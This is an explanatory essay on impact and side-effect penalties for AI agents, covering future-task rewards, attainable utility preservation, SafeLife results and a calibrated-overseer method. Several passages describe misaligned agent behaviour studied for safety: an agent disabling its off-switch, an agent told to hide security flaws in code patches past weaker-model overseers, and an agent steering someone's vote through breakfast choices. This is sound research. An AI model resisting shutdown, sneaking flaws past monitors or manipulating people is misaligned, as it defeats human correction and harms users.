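The choice of units can also affect which side effects are penalised. Naiff and Goel discuss an older proposal to describe the world by billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise the agent when these deviate from their baseline values. In the version they write out, the penalty is the largest deviation in any single measurement. Recording the pressure in pascals instead of bars would then make a change in pressure count 100,000 times as much.

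The discount factor γ also changes the effective weights. Naiff and Goel rewrite the future-task reward as a penalty and point out that a goal's distance from the baseline state acts as a sort of weight. In a deterministic environment, the penalty for destroying task i is F(i) · γ^n′, where n′ is the number of steps the task would have taken from the baseline state. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for the exact agents and 0.95 for the network agents. A task 50 steps away keeps 61% of its weight when γ is 0.99 but only 8% when γ is 0.95. The network agents therefore protected long tasks much less, although F was nominally the same.

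### What β can and cannot correct

Adjusting β, the strength of the impact penalty, doesn't always fix an agent's bad behaviour. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and can choose among several reactions with different waste products. The designer penalises it for the mass of waste it releases, although some waste is toxic and some, such as oxygen, is harmless. If the reaction with the least waste produces mostly toxic waste, the system will choose it at any moderate β. At a high β, it shuts the plant down. No value of β makes it choose a reaction that releases more waste but does no harm.

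Even a penalty that distinguishes between kinds of damage can fail in the same way if its weights are too far off. Krakovna and colleagues intended β to make the penalty outweigh the small gain from walking into the vase but not the large gain from breaking eggs for an omelette. We can work out from the penalty formula when such a β exists.

Suppose that a task is worth R if the agent does it carefully, and that doing it at all destroys options with a total weight of L. By being careless the agent could save effort worth δ, but it would destroy further options with a weight of ℓ. If the agent pays the penalty once, for the state it leaves behind, it has three choices:

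- doing nothing, worth 0
- doing the task carefully, worth R − βL
- doing the task carelessly, worth R + δ − β(L + ℓ)

Careful work beats doing nothing if β is less than R/L, and beats careless work if β is greater than δ/ℓ. A suitable β therefore exists only if

δ/ℓ < R/L

or equivalently, ℓ/L > δ/R. The weight of the optional damage, as a fraction of the weight of the necessary damage, has to be larger than the effort saved as a fraction of what the task is worth.

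Suppose the agent's task in the room with the sand is to make a glass panel, which requires fusing the sand. Let R be 1, and suppose that knocking over the vase on the way saves effort worth 0.1.

| Task distribution | L (fusing the sand) | ℓ (also breaking the vase) | β must be above | β must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on all 200 states | 0.99 | 0.005 | 20 | 1.01 |
| p = 0.05 | 0.941 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.06 |
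| p = 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.02 |
| p = 0.9 | 0.099 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 10.1 |

With equal weights on all states, no β works. Up to a β of about 1.11, the agent makes the panel and breaks the vase, and above that it does nothing. Lindner and colleagues had warned that a designer who lowers β in steps may skip the useful values, but a more careful search would not help here because there are none.

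When useful values of β exist, a coarse search will often find one. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.3 and 1,000, each roughly three times the one before. They kept the highest β that still let the agent do its task, which in the terms used here is a value just below R/L. Neighbouring values in their list differ by a factor of 10/3 at most, so any range that lies within the list and spans a larger factor must contain at least one of them. The upper limit of the useful range is ten times the lower one at p = 0.5 and 91 times at p = 0.9.

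The weights therefore don't have to be exact. In this room, any p above about 0.09 leaves some β at which the agent makes the panel and spares the vase. This tolerance helps when weights are estimated from human judgements, which will be noisy. But the minimum p rises with the effort saved by knocking over the vase. If that effort were worth 0.5 instead of 0.1, p would have to be above 0.33. A room with several fragile objects is harder still, because a single β has to exceed δ/ℓ for every one of them. The lower limit on β therefore depends on the object with the least weight relative to the effort saved by breaking it.

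Only the ratios between weights matter. If a designer adds tasks that the agent could never affect, every loss shrinks in the same proportion, and a larger penalty strength β makes up for it. Lindner and colleagues note that β generally has to convert units as well, since the task reward and the penalty may not be on the same scale.

Lindner and colleagues observe that choosing a penalty strength can amount to setting implied constraints on the agent. In the top row of the table, however, a hard limit would succeed where a penalty fails. A limit between 0.99 and 0.995 on the loss in any one run would allow the panel and forbid breaking the vase, and no penalty strength does the same. To set that limit, the designer would have to know beforehand, to within half a percentage point, how much weight the task must destroy.

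### What a weight of zero means

If every task that needs the vase has a weight of zero, ℓ is zero and no value of β protects the vase. F is a probability distribution, so its weights can't be negative, and a designer can't use it to tell the agent that losing some option, such as making a weapon, would be better than keeping it.

In the AXRP interview, Krakovna says one task might deserve more weight than another because people are more likely to want it or because it matters more to them. In the 2020 formula every goal brings a reward of 1, so F has to account for both. The natural way is to make each task's weight proportional to the probability that someone will want it, multiplied by its value if they do. A task with a 1% chance of coming up would then get the same weight as an everyday chore that is certain to come up, if the task is worth a hundred times as much.

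On this reading, a weight of zero means that nobody will ever want the task, or that nobody would gain anything from it. A designer who forgets a task hasn't made that judgement, but the agent's reward is the same as if they had.

The list of tasks doesn't have to contain everything people might do, as long as some task with enough weight depends on each thing worth keeping. A list without "put flowers in the vase" still protects the vase if it includes "carry water in the vase". The substitute has to depend on the right property, though. "Stand the vase on the shelf" would protect the vase from being smashed but not from a crack that makes it leak, because a leaking vase can still stand on a shelf.

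Sampling can temporarily leave out a task with a small weight. The 2020 agents estimated their reward from ten tasks at a time, and a task with a weight of 0.01 is missing from about 90% of such samples (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). The average is still correct over many training episodes, but an agent that drew only one sample before deciding on an irreversible action would usually ignore the task.

Giving every conceivable task a little weight doesn't solve this, because a small weight adds only a small penalty. With a weight of 0.001 and β at 2, the agent preserves the option only if destroying it would save less than 0.002, which is a fiftieth of what the agent saves by knocking over the vase.

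## Choosing the tasks without human input

A designer who doesn't know what people will want later could protect a large and varied set of tasks, hoping that everything worth keeping is needed for at least some of them. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is the best-known method of this kind. It penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary reward functions. Different versions have used every reward function a computer could represent, randomly generated ones, and ones produced by a neural network.

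*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the observation that designers usually correct a reward function after the agent has done something wrong. The correction only helps if the agent hasn't already ruined what the corrected function would reward. Because nobody knows the correct function in advance, attainable utility preservation (AUP) preserves the agent's ability to pursue a set of other reward functions. Turner and colleagues expect this to preserve its ability to pursue the correct one too, even if the set doesn't include it.

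### The AUP penalty

Let the auxiliary reward functions be R₁ to R_N. For each, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward an agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. AUP is then defined by

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − β · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

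where R is the reward for the current task.

Suppose the set contains three auxiliary tasks: putting flowers in the vase, switching on a lamp, and returning to the door. If the agent does nothing, their values are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, so Scale is 2. If it walks through the vase, the value of the flower task falls to 0, the lamp task rises to 0.75 because the lamp is now closer, and the door task falls to 0.45. Penalty is 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.9, or 0.45 after dividing by Scale. If it walks around the vase instead, only the two small changes remain, and the scaled penalty is 0.05.

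The formula has no explicit weights, but the scale of each reward function acts as a weight. If the designer multiplied the flower reward by ten, the flower task would count ten times as much in both sums, though multiplying all the rewards by ten would change nothing.

Scaling also gives the designer a starting point, β = 1, for the usual search from high β to low. In the 2019 test environments, most episodes end when the agent reaches its goal. The agent can't pursue anything after that, so every auxiliary value drops to zero and Penalty equals Scale. Reaching a goal worth 1 therefore earns 1 − β, and an agent with β above 1 never finishes.

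Some actions cost little whichever auxiliary rewards the designer picks. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, consider two states that an agent can travel between in at most k steps either way. They prove that no reward function with values between 0 and 1 can differ in attainable utility between these states by more than

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

Any such function can be worth at most 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97, which they used, a change that the agent can undo in five steps alters any auxiliary value by at most 14% of that maximum, so the choice of tasks matters mainly for actions that are hard to undo.

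### Why gains count as well as losses

AUP penalises gains as well as losses so that designers can still correct the agent. Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test showed that an agent penalised only for losses may disable the switch. An agent that is off can attain nothing under any auxiliary reward, so if people are about to switch it off, disabling the switch raises every auxiliary value compared with doing nothing. AUP therefore penalises disabling the switch more heavily than almost any other action.

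A penalty that looks only one step ahead can miss most of an action's effect on attainable utility. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting barely reduces its attainable utility. The unscaled penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore only 1, while the full difference between staying on and being off is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. Turner and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts, which simulate the agent doing nothing after each choice, so that it ends up on if it disabled the switch and off if it waited.

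### From every computable goal to random numbers

Turner's original 2018 proposal put every computable utility function in the auxiliary set. Each function gives a history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. A function u has weight 2^(−ℓ(u)), where ℓ(u) is the length in bits of a program that computes u. A function whose program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

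Turner proved that an agent can't change how well it could pursue its own goal without also changing how well it could pursue at least one other. If the set contains every computable goal, every useful action therefore incurs some penalty. But the theorem doesn't establish how much weight the other goal has. "Keep the vase intact" needs a program that can recognise a vase from raw observations, which would probably be long, so its weight could be tiny. Turner conjectured that the content of the goals wouldn't matter much for advanced agents, because nearly all goals depend on power.

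No agent can evaluate infinitely many goals, and Turner's first tests used one utility function for each state of a small board. By 2019 the method used random rewards instead. To make an auxiliary reward function, Turner and colleagues gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, and by default they made 30 such functions for each trial. They tested AUP in five gridworlds, each with one thing for the agent to avoid:

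- pushing a crate into a corner for good (Options)
- bumping into a person who is pacing up and down (Damage)
- disabling the off-switch (Correction)
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back (Offset)
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference).

The agents below planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment. β was 0.67 for the AUP agents and 0.2 for relative reachability.

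| Agent | Auxiliary tasks | Baseline | Changes counted | Gridworlds failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Random rewards | Skipping the latest action | Gains and losses | None |
| AUP, losses only | Random rewards | Skipping the latest action | Losses | Correction |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Random rewards | Doing nothing from the outset | Gains and losses | Offset |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Random rewards | Starting state | Gains and losses | Correction, Interference |
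| Relative reachability | Reaching each state | Doing nothing from the outset | Losses | Correction, Offset |

An agent with no penalty failed Options, Damage and Correction.

AUP did better than relative reachability, but the table doesn't show that the random rewards were the reason. Relative reachability fails the same two gridworlds that AUP fails when it uses relative reachability's baseline or counts only losses. Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion, and expect that relative reachability would pass all five gridworlds with AUP's other design choices. In these small worlds, random rewards worked about as well as a list of every state.

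Turner and colleagues also varied the number of auxiliary rewards, using a version of AUP that learned by trial and error without a model. In the crate puzzle, five random rewards were enough to avoid the side effect. They argue that if different goals had unrelated values, they would have needed an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". They conclude that attainable utilities are correlated across goals, so protecting a few tends to protect the rest.

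### What random rewards protect in a larger world

That correlation may come from the gridworlds. Each has only one thing to damage, like the puzzles used to test future-task rewards, so the values may move together because they have little else to depend on.

The room with the vase and the tray of sand, with its 100 sand patterns and 200 states, has more going on. Suppose each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, as in 2019, and that a patient agent can rake the sand however it likes. The agent will go to the best state within reach and stay there, so its attainable utility per step is roughly the highest number it can reach. On average, the highest of n such random numbers is n/(n + 1), which gives

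- 200/201 = 0.995 if the agent does nothing
- 100/101 = 0.990 if it breaks the vase
- 2/3 = 0.667 if it fuses the sand into one pattern.

Breaking the vase loses 0.005 and fusing the sand loses 0.328, 67 times as much. With equal weights on single-state goals, the difference was only a factor of two. For about half of all random rewards, the best state is one with an intact vase. But breaking it leaves 100 other states available, and the agent can nearly always find one that is almost as good under the random reward, though none would satisfy a person who wants the vase intact.

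At the 2019 settings, the penalty for breaking the vase would be about 0.003. Delaying a goal worth 1 by one step loses the agent 0.004, so it would break the vase to save a step. More random rewards wouldn't help, because they would only bring the average closer to the figures above. More sand makes the problem worse, since the loss from breaking the vase falls to 0.0005 with 1,000 patterns.

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes random auxiliary rewards as "uninformative about the correctly specified reward function". That is true of the random numbers, but the states they apply to carry information about what matters. A gridworld that describes only an agent, some walls and a crate leaves out details such as the dust on the floor. Random rewards worked there partly because the designers had left out nearly everything that didn't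 matter.

Random rewards should do better at protecting things that almost every goal requires. An agent that is off gets nothing under any auxiliary reward, so random rewards can protect the off-switch even if none of them refers to it. The same argument applies to large changes in an agent's energy, money or freedom to act, which was the kind of impact Turner had in mind in 2018. It doesn't apply to breaking a vase, which matters to few goals and has little effect on the agent's ability to pursue the others.

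### A reward learned from images

The strongest evidence that AUP can work in a large world comes from SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced the game as a test for side effects. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their number of living neighbours. The agent earns points for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red ones. The first agents trained on the game performed well but caused large side effects.

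In the 2020 experiments, Turner and colleagues measured side effects as damage to green patterns, which the agent's reward ignored. They compared where the green cells were at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. Disturbing one pattern typically added 4 to the side-effect score.

Learning to pursue a reward with a separate random number for each state would have taken far too much experience in a game this large, so the experiment used a single auxiliary reward based on images. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, then learned to reduce each observation to one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning to maximise this reward, then trained on its actual task with the AUP penalty while β rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

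Side effects fell to 28% of the unpenalised agent's level in the easiest building task, 63% in a building task with more green cells, and 39% in one where new cells appeared at random. In the task of removing red cells, they fell by only a quarter. The AUP agent earned at least about as much reward as the unpenalised agent, except in the building task with more green cells. These figures are somewhat uncertain. In a separate sweep over settings, the same configuration left just over half the side effects on the easiest task. According to an appendix, performance seemed sensitive to which levels the game generated.

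Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder auxiliary reward, a random weighted sum of the brightness of each part of a shrunken image. It made no difference in the removal task but cut side effects by 48% in the task with randomly appearing cells. They took this as a sign that AUP works, to varying degrees, for a wide range of uninformative rewards.

The weighted sum avoids the problem with the sand because it adds up separate features. Suppose a reward function gives a random amount between 0 and 1 for an intact vase, plus another amount for the sand pattern. Breaking the vase then loses 0.5 on average, however many patterns the sand can form. But when the features are pixels, an object covering fifty of them counts roughly fifty times as much as an object covering one. The autoencoder probably has a similar bias, since its one number has to capture whatever differs most between images. Green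 patterns are prominent on a SafeLife screen, but a wedding ring beside a sink would barely affect either reward.

SafeLife couldn't reveal this bias because its side-effect score counted only one kind of object. The agent never had to sacrifice something conspicuous but worthless to save something small and valuable. In two of the four tasks, a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state even led to fewer side effects than AUP, though the agent earned less reward. Few things in those tasks change unless the agent changes them, so leaving everything alone is close to the right behavior.

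The 2020 paper also tested one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards and unexpectedly found that four and eight did worse than one, although more had been better in the gridworlds. This probably doesn't show that a more varied set of tasks is harmful, because the tests kept the encoding at one dimension by default and every auxiliary reward was a function of that encoding. The extra rewards would therefore have been exact or rescaled copies of the first. Encodings with more dimensions would have allowed different tasks, but they mostly increased side effects too, apparently because the agent had trouble learning the value of the resulting rewards.

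Why a single reward worked remains unclear. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for many goals at once, so the damage can be detected using almost any one of them. They also noticed that AUP agents learned their tasks faster than unpenalised agents once the penalty began. The penalty may therefore have helped the agents learn to play well, in which case part of the drop in side effects came from better learning rather than from protecting future tasks.

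### Tasks picked by the designer

Turner and colleagues had already suggested a less arbitrary auxiliary set in 2019. A designer could train an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. The learned value functions would become the auxiliary set for a more ambitious job, and the agent would be penalized for anything that affected those three kinds of work. The designer would need to know which jobs were relevant but wouldn't have to list side effects. Turner and colleagues offered this as speculation and did not test it.

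Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, suggests an auxiliary task because of its importance for human control: whether people can still switch the agent off. The work extends AUP to agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. In its simplest, one-round version, the penalty is

(1/k) · Σᵢ | E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ] |

Here b is the agent's belief about the state before it acts, b′ is its belief afterwards, and each of the k auxiliary functions uᵢ scores a state between 0 and 1. One of them can be a function that equals 1 if the off-switch works and 0 if it doesn't.

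The average gives every auxiliary the same weight. If the set had 30 members and the agent disabled the switch without affecting the other 29, the penalty would be at most 1/30. Nayebi avoids relying on this penalty by scoring the switch separately. The agent's overall score combines, in decreasing order of weight, deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for disabling the switch.

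Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, an agent that maximises this score always waits for a person's decision, leaves the switch working and chooses an action with no impact penalty. The proof requires only that the auxiliary functions be sufficiently diverse. This makes the result general but limits what it shows about side effects. The theorem still holds if none of the functions registers a broken vase, even though breaking it then incurs no penalty.

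A designer can give the off-switch a very high weight without asking anyone, because whatever people turn out to want, they will need to be able to stop an agent that is doing something else. Few other future tasks are needed regardless of what people want.

### Calibrating the penalty

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a May 2026 paper by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, identifies three limitations of AUP. The agent has to learn an optimal value function for every auxiliary reward, the designer has no principled way to choose β, and nothing guarantees how often harm will occur. Their method replaces the value functions with overseers, which can be any programs that give an action a score. For a proposed action a and a cautious default action a₀, the penalty is

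Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − β · Δ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the penalty strength:

β_new = β + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the loss rate the designer is willing to accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful action with a loss of 1 raises β by 0.285, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel out one harmful one, so the rate settles at one in twenty.

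Overman and Bayati prove that after t + 1 actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((β̄ − β₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

where β₀ is the initial penalty strength and β̄ is a level at which the agent always takes the default action. If β₀ is 0, β̄ is 3 and η is 0.3, the second term is 11/(t + 1), or under four percentage points after 300 actions. The proof assumes that the default action is harmless and that the overseers give every other action a score at least slightly different from the default's. It makes no assumption about which situations the agent will face.

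They tested the method on 300 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each bug, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the experimenters secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers running a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing four random files from the project. The patch with the least effort was the default.

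| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the target with anywhere from one to ten overseers, but the update rule can enforce the target even with poor overseers, because β keeps rising until the agent falls back on the default often enough. The number of bugs solved is a better measure of how well the overseers separate good patches from bad ones. At the 5% target, the system solved 2.3 percentage points more of the bugs than the default did, out of a possible gain of 17 points.

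The absolute value in the penalty may cause part of that drawback. A patch that every overseer rates two points better than the default gets the same penalty as one they all rate two points worse. In AUP, penalising gains discouraged the agent from disabling its off-switch, but here it can also discourage the agent from choosing a better patch.

The method did better in a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices. Five overseers each judged one concern, such as honesty or fairness. Without a penalty, the agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5, though the difference in reward was well within the variation between runs. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5.

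Calibration provides a way to choose β, but it doesn't replace the weights on different tasks. If the overseers barely distinguish a harmful action from the default, only a very high β will prevent it, and that β will also rule out many harmless actions. Calibration also requires checking after each action whether harm occurred. In the software test, the experimenters knew because they had ordered the flaws. Someone running a household robot would need another way to decide what counts as a loss, and assigning a larger loss to some broken objects than to others would mean setting weights by hand again.

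## When the measure protects the wrong options

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that has to reach the far side of a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and the quickest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. Armstrong asks whether the robot can undo what it has done.

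That depends on why the water mattered. If any water will do, the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If a factory needs that exact balance of salts, restoring it will take a lot of careful work. If the water came from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, nothing can replace it.

We can put these cases into the future-task formula with made-up numbers. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the list contains one task, which the full bucket already satisfies. The baseline score is then 1.

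| What the water is for | Steps needed to restore it | Score after the kick | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of water | 2 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| An industrial process | 30 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Remembering a husband | Impossible | 0 | 1 |

The kick is physically identical each time, yet the loss varies by a factor of five.

Armstrong argues that the robot should sometimes kick the bucket, because almost any action does irreparable harm according to some possible goal, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. Only human preferences determine when it should kick the bucket and when it should go round it.

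### Why some list of what matters is unavoidable

In an earlier essay, *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong argues that every action is irreversible if we look closely enough. A robot that crosses a room stirs the air, and nobody could restore the convection currents exactly. A measure that protects the vase but ignores the currents depends on a judgment about which changes matter, even if the designer made that judgment unknowingly by leaving the air out of the model.

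This causes trouble in chaotic environments, where tiny disturbances grow into large differences. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost anything an agent does there will make the world very different from the baseline. Every action then gets a large penalty, so the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers β until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent serious harm, because it doesn't distinguish an ordinary change in the weather from a hurricane. Better prediction makes this worse, since an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more of them.

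Exempting these remote consequences altogether would be risky too. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna imagines an agent that gives Charlie apricots for breakfast, although he wants biscuits, because this will eventually change how he votes. An agent that was not penalized for such effects could use them deliberately. Krakovna leans towards discouraging them but says that nobody has a good definition of these effects.

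Armstrong's essay also gives a more contrived example, in which an AI can either turn on one of several coloured lights in a room or start a nuclear war. Someone could write a utility function that treats a yellow light in that room as the worst possible disaster, so that starting the war has less impact than turning on the yellow light. No AI can therefore have a low impact according to every possible utility function.

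One commenter objected that a sensible AI would never consider such a function, and that programmers often get decent results on problems that have no fully general solution. Armstrong replied that someone still has to at least partly define which functions are reasonable, and that this was his point.

Averaging weakens the example too. If a measure gives equal weight to 1,000 functions with scores between 0 and 1, the yellow-light function can contribute at most a thousandth of the maximum penalty, while a nuclear war would affect nearly all the functions' scores. But averaging doesn't solve the problem of the convection currents, because air can be arranged in far more ways than vases can. Equal weights on detailed states would mostly protect the air, just as they favoured the tray of sand over the vase.

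### Replacement cost and energy as substitutes for values

Two people who replied to Armstrong tried to distinguish the buckets without using human preferences. Michael Cohen suggested that AUP might do it by reflecting how hard the water is to replace. For most utility functions, a new bucket with the same mixture of salts is as good as the old one, so the loss from spilling the water is roughly what it takes to make more. The penalty would then be larger for an expensive mixture than for a cheap one, and larger for a mixture with many uses than for one with few.

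Cohen was very unsure whether AUP works this way in practice. If it does, it would handle the industrial water well. It would still fail with the bathwater, because that water is hard to replace only for the purpose that matters.

Donald Hobson proposed looking further ahead. If water with slightly the wrong salt content would make a nuclear reactor explode, the spill has a very large physical effect later. He suggested forbidding actions that knowably affect large amounts of energy. The robot could still shuffle a pack of cards or disturb the weather in the ordinary way, since it would be as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one, but it couldn't twitch its elbow in a way it knew would cause one.

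This rule protects the reactor, but spilling the bathwater has no large effect on energy. The rule also doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so the robot couldn't use the same twitch to stop a hurricane.

Both proposals handle some large losses without input from people, but neither handles an object that matters only because of what it means to someone. Krakovna identified this as the core of Armstrong's objection: a value-agnostic measure, which uses no information about what people want, can't detect whether the water has sentimental value. On AXRP, she says a measure that is both value-agnostic and useful is probably impossible, and she credits this point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah. She adds that value-agnosticism may not be an important aim.

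### Penalty strength and task weights

In her reply to Armstrong, Krakovna would use the penalty strength, β, to express how much the bucket matters compared with the robot's task. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer sets β low and the robot kicks the bucket. She would use weights on future tasks to express how much the water matters in itself. The bathwater would get a high weight, and ordinary pool water little or none.

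The measure has to rely mainly on the weights to distinguish harmless side effects from harmful ones, because a β low enough to let the robot kick the bucket also lowers the penalty for knocking over a child standing by the pool.

Suppose reaching the fire sooner is worth 5. If spilling the bucket destroys options with a weight of 0.001 and injuring the child destroys options with a weight of 0.5, any β between 10 and 5,000 makes the robot kick the bucket and avoid the child. If the two weights were equal, no β would make it do both. The same applies if the robot passes two buckets, one with bathwater and one with pool water.

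Krakovna added that the weights don't necessarily require human input, since it may be possible to infer people's preferences from the starting state. She was content with a measure using some information about values, provided it needed less than would be required to learn human values in general. Armstrong replied that in that case they fully agreed.

### Turner's case for measuring power

Turner thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. In his view, the purpose of an impact measure is to stop an agent from taking away people's power to get what they want. If the agent leaves that power alone, people can still correct it, and it doesn't matter what physical changes it has made. He also doubted that AUP would endanger the bucket, because kicking it into the pool would change attainable utility for most goals.

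In later work, Turner illustrates the idea with stars that nobody could ever reach. Rearranging them would change the universe enormously without affecting anyone's prospects, whereas an asteroid hitting the Earth would matter to everyone living there, whatever their goals.

This account fits catastrophes well, because they threaten things that nearly every goal requires. Even for catastrophes, though, AUP as tested measures the agent's own power, which can differ from people's power.

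The bathwater raises a different problem. AUP assumes, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* puts it, that actions with large effects on many auxiliary objectives probably have large effects on the true objective too. Even if that is correct, an action can have a large effect on the true objective and little effect on the others. Spilling the bathwater, like breaking the vase under random rewards, may barely affect any objective except the true one, so a measure of power would give the robot little reason to go round. Such a measure might prevent an agent from taking over a city but not from causing this kind of damage while cleaning a house.

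Turner had also claimed that AUP doesn't depend on how the agent describes the world. Krakovna replied that this holds only for descriptions that distinguish any two situations people value differently. A description that treats all buckets of water alike misses some of these distinctions, and a value-agnostic measure can't detect this.

Turner's later theoretical work does allow for information about what people want. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests defining a negative side effect as something that reduces the potential value for the true reward function, which the agent doesn't know. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) models this as a game in which an AI assistant learns its true objective only after a delay. Until then, it has a prior, which assigns a probability to each objective the person might have.

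The paper proves that the assistant should trade off the reward it expects in the meantime against its ability to achieve a wide range of plausible objectives later. With P(i) for the prior probability of objective i, that ability amounts to an average of the form

Σᵢ P(i) · V*ᵢ(s)

This has the same form as the unfiltered future-task reward, but with the prior P in place of the task distribution F, so the weights are now beliefs about what the person wants.

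The robot at the pool therefore needs a reasonable estimate of how likely it is that someone is keeping the water, but it doesn't need to know what the water is for. Suppose that going round is a loss of 1 and that spilling water someone is keeping is a loss of 10 to that person. If 2% of buckets beside pools contain such water, the expected loss from spilling is 0.2, which is less than 1, so the robot should run through. If it sees a handwritten label that raises the probability to 90%, the expected loss is 9 and it should go round. An agent with random goals would ignore the label.

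### When the measure and the reward share a mistake

Turner has also argued against basing an impact measure on learned values. Designers need impact measures mostly because they may fail to give an agent the right values, and a measure built from learned values can fail for the same reason. He added that if a value-based measure were reliable enough to trust and could tell good changes from bad, it would already solve the alignment problem, because an agent could minimise the bad changes. He made these arguments in a list of requirements that he no longer endorses as a way of grading impact measures, but the worry about shared failure doesn't depend on the list.

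The size of the problem depends on how much the mistakes overlap:

P(both fail) = P(reward is wrong) × P(penalty misses the harm, given that the reward is wrong)

Suppose the reward function omits something valuable in 10% of cases. If the penalty independently fails to protect it in 10% of those cases, both fail in 1% of all cases. If the penalty comes from the same model of human values and has exactly the same omissions, both fail in 10% of all cases, so the penalty adds no protection.

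But a value-agnostic measure may not do any better. Even though it doesn't inherit the reward function's mistakes, if it never detects the loss of sentimental objects, both safeguards again fail in 10% of such cases. Turner's argument therefore favours value-agnostic measures only for harms they can detect, such as an agent disabling its off-switch. For other harms, a measure based on learned values can still help if its mistakes differ at least partly from those in the reward. Designers might achieve this by using different data or asking different people.

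Krakovna suggests on AXRP that a separate penalty people have helped to specify might also be easier to inspect than a single reward function containing everything. She isn't certain of this, or that such a penalty would be easier to learn than values in general.

### Whether a rough list is enough

Armstrong is more hopeful about what the list has to contain. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* points out that people who disagree about politics or morality can still agree that a robot shouldn't needlessly smash vases and needn't worry about convection currents. This shared part of human preferences must therefore be easier to specify than everything someone values. But Armstrong says many researchers expect to add the list once they have the right formula, whereas his own failed attempts suggest that the list is much harder than everything else.

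*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of impact-measure research from DeepMind, similarly suggests that keeping an agent able to pursue the right goal may be more feasible than making sure it learns that goal.

Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant where a penalty on the mass of waste favours a toxic reaction. Their example supports the idea that rough preferences can be enough. Suppose two reactions each earn 10 a day, but one releases a tonne of toxic waste and the other releases three tonnes of oxygen.

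| Choice | Penalty by mass | Penalty with oxygen weighted at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic reaction | 10 − β | 10 − β |
| Oxygen reaction | 10 − 3β | 10 − 0.03β |
| Shutting down | 0 | 0 |

If the system counts only mass, it does not choose the oxygen reaction at any positive β. With the lower weight on oxygen, it chooses that reaction at any positive β up to about 333.

Any weight below a third makes the system prefer the oxygen reaction to the toxic one, so the designer didn't need to pick exactly 0.01. They only needed to know that a tonne of toxic waste is more than three times as bad as a tonne of oxygen, which hardly anyone would dispute.

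The bathwater is a harder test. People might all agree that a robot shouldn't pour away a dead man's last bath, but the robot still wouldn't know which bucket contains it. A shared list covers kinds of objects and activities, but this bucket matters because of one person's life, so the robot would also need local information, from the owner or from a sign such as the label.

### How wrong weights affect behaviour

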